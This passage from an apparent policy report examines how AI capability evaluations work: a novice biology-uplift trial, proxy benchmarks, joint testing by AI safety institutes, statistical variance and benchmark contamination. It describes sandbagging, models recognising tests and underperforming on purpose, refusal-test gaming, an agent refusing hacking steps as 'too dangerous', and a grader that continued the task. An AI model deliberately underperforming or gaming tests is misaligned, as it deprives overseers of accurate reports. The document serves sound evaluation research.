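A later and much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

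The five tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

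The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that access made success less likely, to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves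 less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, says that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

How participants used the models helps explain why the gains were small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and beginners could not always spot the errors. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

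The trial leaves out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The models are also old. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and later models may give better advice or be easier for beginners to use. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

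### The same generation of models on written questions

Models from that period scored very well on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave that test and seven others to 57 novices, some with access to AI models and some with only the internet. The laboratory trial also used several of these models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

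| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not tested |

The written rows give average scores, and the laboratory rows give the share of people who succeeded. Scores on the two written tests look low because each question has several correct statements, and a person has to pick all of them and no others.

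Across all eight tests, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 4.16, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. The factor of 3.4 is well above the laboratory trial's 1.4, and above the top of that trial's interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but it is the best available evidence that, in mid-2025, written tests exaggerated how much models helped beginners in the laboratory.

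A benchmark that tests only the model does not measure how much of the benefit is lost when people use it. Some was lost even before lab work began. On LAB-Bench, a written test of biology research skills, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. Many participants did not get the models' best answers, or did not trust correct ones.

On a longer virology design task, AI made no clear difference. Participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Everyone had received the key paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models usually help by finding such information. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. But if their explanation is right, the amount of help a test detects depends heavily on what testers give the comparison group.

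The study has other weaknesses. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI or SecureBio, which build evaluations of this kind. These weaknesses probably don't explain a gap this large, but an independent replication would be useful.

### What defenders of proxies can still claim

Defenders of proxy scores can accept nearly all of this, because they need a score only to help decide which models need a closer look, not to measure danger. Testers can set aside models that score below a threshold, such as the 60% line in STREAM's example, and examine the rest with slower, more expensive methods, such as questioning by specialists or a study with human participants.

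Romero-Severson and colleagues, who have run a laboratory study, agree that nobody could run one for every new model, because designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and doing the work takes weeks to months. They recommend running a few large laboratory studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building benchmarks around those points. Such a benchmark might show a model a photograph of an instrument and ask which control to use. It would still be a proxy, but there would be evidence that its questions matter in practice.

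Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test gives high scores to 9 of these 10 and to 30 of the 90 harmless ones. The first row of the table shows the result of screening with this test, and the other two rows show what happens when the test goes wrong.

| State of the test | Low scorers | Dangerous low scorers | High scorers | Dangerous high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 61 | 1 (2%) | 39 | 9 (23%) |
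| Saturated | 0 | None | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Four dangerous models hide their ability | 65 | 5 (8%) | 35 | 5 (14%) |

While the test works, a low score cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2%. A high score is much weaker evidence, since three-quarters of the high scorers are harmless. But testers have to study only the 39 high scorers closely instead of all 100 models, and they will catch nine of the ten dangerous ones.

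Testers can rule out danger from a low score only if they know that an attacker would need the knowledge in the test and they have seen the model's best performance. Li and colleagues argued that attackers would need the knowledge tested in WMDP. This is plausible for a beginner who depends on the model for everything, but less convincing for trained biologists, who already have the basic knowledge and may want help with something else, such as planning or data analysis.

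A person working with a model may do better than the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI averaged 27.8%, while the best model on its own scored 21.1%. Some participants had found the questions online, which may explain part of the difference. Participants could also consult several models and compare their answers, as an attacker could, so a model with a low score may still help someone who uses it alongside others.

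A high score needs less evidence behind it if it only triggers another test. Testers have to be confident that few dangerous models will score below the threshold, but false alarms waste only time and money. The 2025 results don't count against proxies used this way. Models did well on written tests, and researchers followed up in a laboratory and found a modest effect. Blocking the models based on the written scores alone would have been a mistake.

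The laboratory result could also help to set the threshold. If a new model does no better on written tests than the models of mid-2025, it probably gives beginners no more help than those models did, provided beginners use it in much the same way. A model that scores far higher is outside the range the trial covered and needs a new trial.

This defence depends on the expensive test being available and informative. Hong and colleagues studied 153 people over eight weeks and still could not tell whether the models had helped a lot or slightly hindered. Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with an unreleased model, and only to test its hacking ability. If a biology proxy indicated danger under a similar time limit, officials would have to rely on quicker studies, such as a written trial with human participants, which have some of the same weaknesses as the proxy.

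### When every model scores high

When a proxy is saturated, as in the second row of the table, every model scores above the line, so testers cannot rule any out. Models above the line are also no more likely to be dangerous than models chosen at random, so testers have to examine all of them or find another way to choose.

Raising the threshold helps only for a while, because scores bunch together near the top. On a test with 600 questions, a gap between 95% and 97% could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining errors may also come from faulty questions, so a model could score higher by matching wrong answers in the key rather than by being better at biology.

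Writing harder questions, the usual remedy, will spread the models' scores out again but will not always make the test more valid. The novices in the laboratory trial failed because they had trouble choosing materials and recognising bad advice, not because they lacked obscure knowledge of virology. A new set of expert questions could rank the models clearly and still miss those difficulties. Testers could instead make the task more realistic, for example by having the model advise someone who describes a problem vaguely and leaves out the important detail.

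Comparisons with experts also become less useful at this stage. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four written tests that had expert scores. A threshold set at expert level on those tests would flag 2025 models and any better ones, even though the laboratory trial found only a modest benefit.

### When a model recognises the test

Some recent models can tell, at least sometimes, that they are being tested. Such a model might deliberately give wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. This can happen without a human-like motive, because training may have taught the model to behave differently when a prompt looks like an examination, or because its developer may want a low score.

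In the third row of the table, four of the nine dangerous models that would have scored high hide their ability. As a result, 8% of the low scorers are dangerous, only slightly below the 10% that testers started with. High scores are more reliable because a model cannot fake knowledge it lacks. Unless the answers have leaked, a high score is evidence of knowledge whether or not the model recognised the test.

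Refusal tests have the opposite problem, because a model looks safe in them by declining to help. Prandi and colleagues warn that training can teach models to refuse in obvious test situations while leaving worse tendencies in place. DualChem avoids openly malicious requests, which should make its questions look less like a test, but an ordinary user would still be unlikely to send 600 chemistry questions in a row, all in the same format.

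None of the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined has a question on evading human oversight, so their scores give no sign that a model might be underperforming on purpose. Testers can look for hidden ability by rewriting questions to resemble ordinary requests and checking whether the score changes. If the developer allows it, they can also train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If its score on the remaining questions then rose far more than so few examples could explain, that would suggest the model could already answer them.

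Studies with human participants have an advantage because a model would have more trouble recognising a test from their messages than from a long list of multiple-choice questions. People in the AI group of the laboratory trial sent about 23 messages a day for eight weeks, and many of those messages must have looked much like a biology student's.

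## Whether two institutions running the same test get the same result

If one laboratory reports that a model scored 60% and another reports 66% on the same questions, officials cannot rely much on either figure. The case for a shared test depends on such gaps being rare or easy to explain. The International Network has run three joint exercises that provide evidence on this, mostly with open models and public benchmarks. The models and their scores are now outdated, but the exercises are still useful because the institutes investigated why results differed and often traced the differences to details such as how a program reads an answer.

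| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | English, plus a benchmark in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking | 10 | Singapore, with reruns by Australia and Japan; Britain for hacking |
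| July 2025 | Unnamed, two in each half | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data; hacking | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office for hacking |

### Three institutes and a school maths test

In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage, to check whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes knew the first two were probably saturated, but they mainly wanted to practise running a test together.

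On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
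| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, so the model appeared to make nearly three times as many mistakes in Singapore. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text, and in how much text they let the model write. For example, a program that looks for "1200" might mark "1,200 eggs" as wrong, and a model that reaches its length limit halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer. After the teams fixed these problems, the same model scored 96.2% in Singapore.

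The institutes deliberately prompted the model differently on SQuAD2.0. Singapore and Britain gave it basic instructions and did not ask for written reasoning, though Singapore included four examples and Britain none. The American team asked for reasoning, wrote much more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them, and its score was 9.4 points higher than Britain's. None of these scores is a mistake, since the American team put more effort into elicitation. But if an agency had set a threshold of 80% for some dangerous ability, a gap like this would have determined whether the model crossed it. The institutes responded by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies.

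The teams used two testing programs, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to discuss how to make them work together. Using two programs takes more effort, but it can expose a parsing error that all the institutes would share if they ran the same one.

Only the American team ran MMMLU, so the benchmark provides no evidence about agreement between institutes. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team wrote its reasoning examples in English even for questions in other languages, which may have widened the gap.

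### Translated questions and automated marking

For the exercise presented in Paris in February 2025, Network members tested whether models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and translated these into more than 6,000 new prompts.

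Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot and wrote a common guide for the people who marked the answers. This kept the settings constant, but most of the exercise therefore compared languages and markers instead of laboratories. Australia reran the Mandarin tests and Japan reran the Japanese ones, both with the same settings but in a slightly different inference environment (the hardware and software that run the model). These reruns came closest to a direct replication, but *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives no figures for how far the results differed.

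Translating a prompt can change what it tests. The Canadian team checked answers in Cantonese from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped someone copy the poem there would be doing nothing wrong. English names in translated prompts also caused problems, because few real users would mix languages that way.

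In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark answers and then had people mark them independently. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The automated marker accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

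These disagreements are large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to measure. Safeguards in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. With marking errors of nearly 19% in Japanese, a comparison based on automated marks alone might have reflected the marker's errors more than the model's behaviour, unless those errors cancelled out.

The human reviewers were not perfectly consistent either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. But when reviewers gave different verdicts on an English answer and its translated counterpart, the model's answers really did differ in more than 80% of cases, which suggests the human marks were fairly reliable.

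Britain led a second set of tests on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on a benchmark developed by France and on Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect throughout. They also set the number of attempts at ten and the length of each run at 100 messages, and fixed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The Network reported that this saved time afterwards, because nobody had to work out which differences came from the set-up.

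### Agents, token limits and broken tasks

Agents are harder to test consistently because they use tools, take many steps and can fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. The Network studied these problems in its third exercise, published at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Nine members took part, including the European Commission but not the United States.

Singapore led the half of the testing that covered fraud and leaks of private information. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools such as email and file search. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how difficult it was to agree on what counted as safe. Members had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Institutes that answered differently would give opposite marks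 to the same behaviour.

Two language models also marked the agents' work. They disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and both were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but the automated markers sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. The first version of the marking instructions listed only ways to fail, so the team rewrote it to define success as well.

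In the hacking half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three started with the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to two standard programming tools. Each then varied different ones.

Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, and neither rewording the instructions nor removing one tool had a statistically significant effect. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that small differences can matter a lot. One possible reason is that both models solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, so their scores could not fall much. Another is that the institutes varied settings they already knew about, whereas the 2024 problems came from details nobody had thought to compare.

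Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperature settings, while Model F was much less sensitive to temperature. (The summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, names the models the other way round, probably by mistake.) Both models were tested at the same temperatures, but two related settings differed. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely next tokens, which limited how erratic it could become, while Model E had no such limit. Two laboratories that report the same temperature may therefore still run a model differently.

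Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though Model E had used up its original allowance on about 81% of the tasks it failed. In the transcripts, Model E repeated itself, while Model F tended to give up early. The British institute warned that a more capable model might benefit from the extra tokens, and recommended trying several limits on a comparable model first.

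Faults in the test also showed up in the transcripts. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, neither agent could download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may have understated what the models could do.

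No later exercise seems to have been published. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), which classified each institute's role in the three exercises, found none after July 2025. Models changed a great deal in the more than a year between those dates. None of the three exercises tested knowledge of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so there is no published evidence of this kind on whether two governments would get the same result on such a test.

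### British and American work on logs

Technical cooperation continued after the American absence in July 2025. The third exercise used a version of Cybench written by NIST's centre, and the centre and the British institute had earlier examined a model together before its release. In 2026 a group of researchers, mainly from the British institute but including one from NIST's centre and others from universities and research organisations, published a guide to reading AI test logs.

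*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers define what they want to find out, organise the logs, read some of them, and narrow the question to something they can detect. They then build a scanner, a program or language model that searches every log for it. Finally, they check the scanner against human judgement and analyse its results.

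Their main example is a Cybench test that ran each of the 40 tasks ten times. The model did worse than expected, and some transcripts showed it declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping partway through. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The team therefore built a scanner that sorted each run into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. An early version of the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it.

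If one laboratory's wording triggers more refusals, its score will be lower even though the tasks and the model are identical. Readers could see the extra refusals in the logs but not in the final percentages.

Sharing logs is harder when they contain hazardous material. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that developers and testers release logs by default, with restricted access for independent evaluators where necessary. It also proposes a public record of the known faults in each benchmark, so that the next institute to use Intercode, for example, would not have to rediscover the misnamed file.

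### How much variation is due to chance

When two institutions get different results, they need to know whether chance could explain the gap before they look for a difference in settings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, including those nobody has written.

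At one extreme, a model that scores 60% on a 600-question test gets the same 360 questions right every time. Every run then gives exactly 60%, so a single run is enough to know the benchmark accuracy. The generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different 600 questions might have given 58% or 63%. At the other extreme, the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on every run. Its score will then move by about two points from run to run, even on identical questions.

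Real models fall between these extremes. If *pᵢ* is the chance that a model gets question *i* right on any one run, and *p* is the average of these chances, the variation splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = spread of *pᵢ* between questions + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The spread between questions reflects that some are harder for the model than others. The last term measures how inconsistent the model's answers are when the same question is repeated. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by 600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2 points for generalized accuracy (the margins of error in earlier sections are about twice the standard error). The standard error for benchmark accuracy uses only the last term, so it can range from zero to 2 points.

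Keller and colleagues separate the two parts with generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The researchers treat the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions and estimate everything at once from repeated answers by many models. HiBayES, the statistical software that the British institute used in the July 2025 exercise, relies on the same family of statistical models.

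The team tested the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). When its assumptions held, the approach gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower margins of error. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, a tester could say that one model did better on the benchmark, but not that it was better at the subject.

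NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the penguin problems were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. A laboratory that repeated the test could therefore expect a steadier score on the penguin problems than on the logic task.

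The method requires more assumptions than a simple average, for example about how question difficulty is distributed. Testers can check some of these assumptions, and a failed check can point to a badly designed benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

### How consistent agents are

The 14-model study behind Princeton University's comment to NIST measured agents' inconsistency over more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the study to 15 models. It scores the consistency of a task's outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes out of five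 give 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. The formula equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it is a rescaled version of the inconsistency term in NIST's analysis.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Results were also inconsistent in the July 2025 exercise, where Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. A laboratory that ran each task once could get a noticeably different score the next day. The uncertainty in that exercise fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were little better than five.

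Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents often handled technical failures well, such as a tool that did not respond, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Two laboratories could therefore write equally clear prompts and still get different results. The study used only two benchmarks, neither of which tested weapons knowledge, and single written questions may be less sensitive to wording than long tasks. The safest course is for laboratories to use identical wording when comparing results and to test other wordings separately.

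### Two laboratories, 60% and 66%

Laboratories that calibrate weights or thermometers regularly measure the same object and compare their results, a practice called interlaboratory comparison. They often summarise the difference with a score, here called *E*:

*E* = difference / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the laboratories' expanded uncertainties, usually twice their standard errors. By convention, an *E* above 1 or below −1 means the results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

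Suppose two laboratories run the same 600 questions on the same model and get 60% and 66%:

1. The standard errors are √(0.60 × 0.40 / 600), or 2.0 points, and √(0.66 × 0.34 / 600), or 1.9 points.
2. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.8 points. The gap of 6 points is about 2.2 times as large.
3. The expanded uncertainties are 4.0 and 3.9 points, so *E* is 6 / √(4.0² + 3.9²), or about 1.1.

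The result is slightly over the limit. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

That calculation assumes that each laboratory drew its own 600 questions, so one might have received an easier set. But they used the same questions, so only the model's inconsistency or a difference in protocol can explain the gap. If half the variation comes from differences between questions, each standard error falls to about 1.4 points, the gap becomes about three times the standard error of the difference, and *E* rises to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 300 comparisons, so a difference in protocol is then a much more likely explanation.

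The laboratories can also check this without assuming how the variation splits, by comparing their results question by question. Suppose they disagree on 144 questions, with only the first laboratory's run correct on 54 and only the second's correct on 90. If the protocols were equivalent, the disagreements should divide roughly evenly. The difference of 36 divided by the square root of 144 is 3, so the result is three standard errors from an even split.

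The same calculation can be applied to the 2024 results. The Network published an uncertainty of 0.6 points for the British score on GSM8K and 0.5 for the American score. It did not define these figures, but they match the standard errors expected for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. If they are standard errors, the remaining gap of 1.6 points gives an *E* of about 1.0, right at the limit, so the scores that the Network described as aligned may still have reflected a small difference in protocol. On SQuAD2.0, the American and British scores give an *E* of about 9, as expected, because the teams had deliberately used different prompts.

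A low *E* does not always mean agreement. With only 50 questions each, two laboratories could differ by 15 points and still have an *E* of about 0.8, because their uncertainties are large. A high *E* doesn't show which laboratory is wrong. In calibration, one laboratory often holds a trusted reference value, but no such value exists for a language model's knowledge of chemistry.

### Which settings to check first

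Checking the laboratories' existing logs first makes sense, because new runs cost money and may introduce new differences.

| Order | What to check | How to check it | What happened in the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marking | Run each laboratory's marking program on both sets of answers | Programs read the same kind of answer differently |
| 2 | Length limits | Count the answers that stop before the end | Different limits changed maths scores |
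| 3 | Refusals and broken tools | Read transcripts where the laboratories disagree | Missing files and failed downloads affected hacking tasks |
| 4 | Versions | Compare the exact model, questions and hosting service | The Network listed these as possible causes |
| 5 | Prompts and examples | Swap prompts and run the test again | Reading scores differed by 9.4 points |
| 6 | Randomness | Match temperature and related settings, then repeat | One model's hacking scores fell as temperature rose |

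Marking is the first thing to check because it is quick to check and has caused trouble before. If the first laboratory's program had failed to read 40 correct answers, that alone could explain the net difference of 36 questions in the example. Model versions also deserve a careful check, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and a host may run a compressed copy that behaves slightly differently.

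If both programs give the same marks and few answers were cut off, the laboratories should check their prompts. They should change one setting at a time, because two errors can cancel out and make a faulty set-up look correct. After finding a cause, each should rerun the full test, not just the questions they disagreed on. Otherwise they would correct mistakes that lowered a score but leave any that raised both.

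A DOE laboratory may be unable to show NIST its transcripts from a classified test. But if the two shared a core of unclassified questions, as suggested earlier, they could run those first, compare every transcript and fix the protocol before anyone opened the rest.

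## Whether a test can be shared without spoiling it

Both laboratories need the questions to compare transcripts in this way, and a wider agreement would give them to several foreign institutes too. Each new holder adds a way for the test to leak. Someone may post a file where the public can find it, or a tester may send the questions to a model running on its developer's computers, and the developer could keep a copy. But restricting a test to a few people also limits who can check it, so its mistakes may last for years.

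As an invented example, suppose each institution that holds a test has a 3% chance of leaking it in a given year and a 30% chance of noticing any particular faulty question. Going from one holder to ten that act independently lowers the chance that a fault goes unnoticed from 70% to about 3%, but raises the chance of at least one leak in a year from 3% to 26%. The improvement in checking depends on all ten institutions looking for faults.

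### How contamination changes a score

Contamination is a model's exposure to test items or answers during training. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published tests.

Suppose a model can truly answer half of all questions like those in a 600-question test, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items. It gets those 120 right, plus half of the remaining 480, for a total of 360, or 60%. If *a* is the model's true ability and *m* is the share of items it has memorised, its score is:

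*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

The margin of error, about four points here, does not account for the extra ten points. The same exposure would raise a weak model's score from 10% to 28% but a strong model's only from 90% to 92%, so contamination also makes models look more alike than they are. If testers knew *m*, they could correct the score by solving the formula for *a*. They rarely know *m*, because companies keep their training data private and a model may have partly memorized an item.

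Leaking a test for dangerous abilities can push a model's score in either direction. A model that has memorised some of the questions can look more dangerous than it is. This can also make other models look safer, because developers compare their models with rivals. If the rivals had memorised part of WMDP, a new model could look safe beside them when it knew just as much. A company with the questions could also train its model to fail them.

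### SWE-bench Verified, a public test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. The original projects, including the human fixes, are public.

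OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one.

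They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the test programs required details missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function, so they rejected repairs that worked. In another 18.8%, the test programs checked for features that the description did not specify. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a model often failed and which were therefore more likely to have faults. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The leading models were already close to that score.

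OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the human repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. OpenAI did not estimate how many problems each model had memorised, so nobody can use its findings to correct the scores.

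Contamination also made the faulty problems misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the test programs required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, but the model's written reasoning correctly identified the version of the software that had introduced it. A question that can't be answered from the information given mainly rewards models trained on the answer. Testers could plant a few such questions in a private test and watch for models that get them right.

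OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited the 731 public tasks in that benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of them are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that they accepted incomplete repairs, so faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

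### FrontierMath, a mostly private test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and Epoch keeps all but 12 of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

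This happened even though Epoch AI had used expert review and offered rewards for finding errors, which is more care than most benchmarks receive. A month before the revision, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking the results.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the errors did little harm to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best. They would matter more to a government that acts when a model's score crosses a fixed threshold, because faulty questions could keep a dangerous model below it.

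A private test can still be open to one of the companies it ranks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. The company can see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them. The holdout set offers a way to check, because a model that had memorised the other 250 should do noticeably worse on it. But with only 50 questions in that set, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 points, so the check would detect only a large advantage.

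Advocates of open tests can cite FrontierMath as evidence that experts make many mistakes when they work in private. Those who favor secrecy can reply that all three models OpenAI tested had been exposed to part of the public coding test. The argument for secrecy is slightly stronger, because the owner of a private test can correct its mistakes, but nobody can remove a published question from models that have already trained on it.

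Publishing FrontierMath might not have exposed its errors sooner. SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half when OpenAI published its audit. In both cases, the organisation that created the test found the errors through a thorough review, with help from AI models. Giving a test to ten institutions will improve it only if some of them have the time and money for a similar review. Such a review may be even more necessary for a biology test, because experts can disagree about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, while a mathematics problem usually has an answer that someone can prove.

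### Cheating during a test

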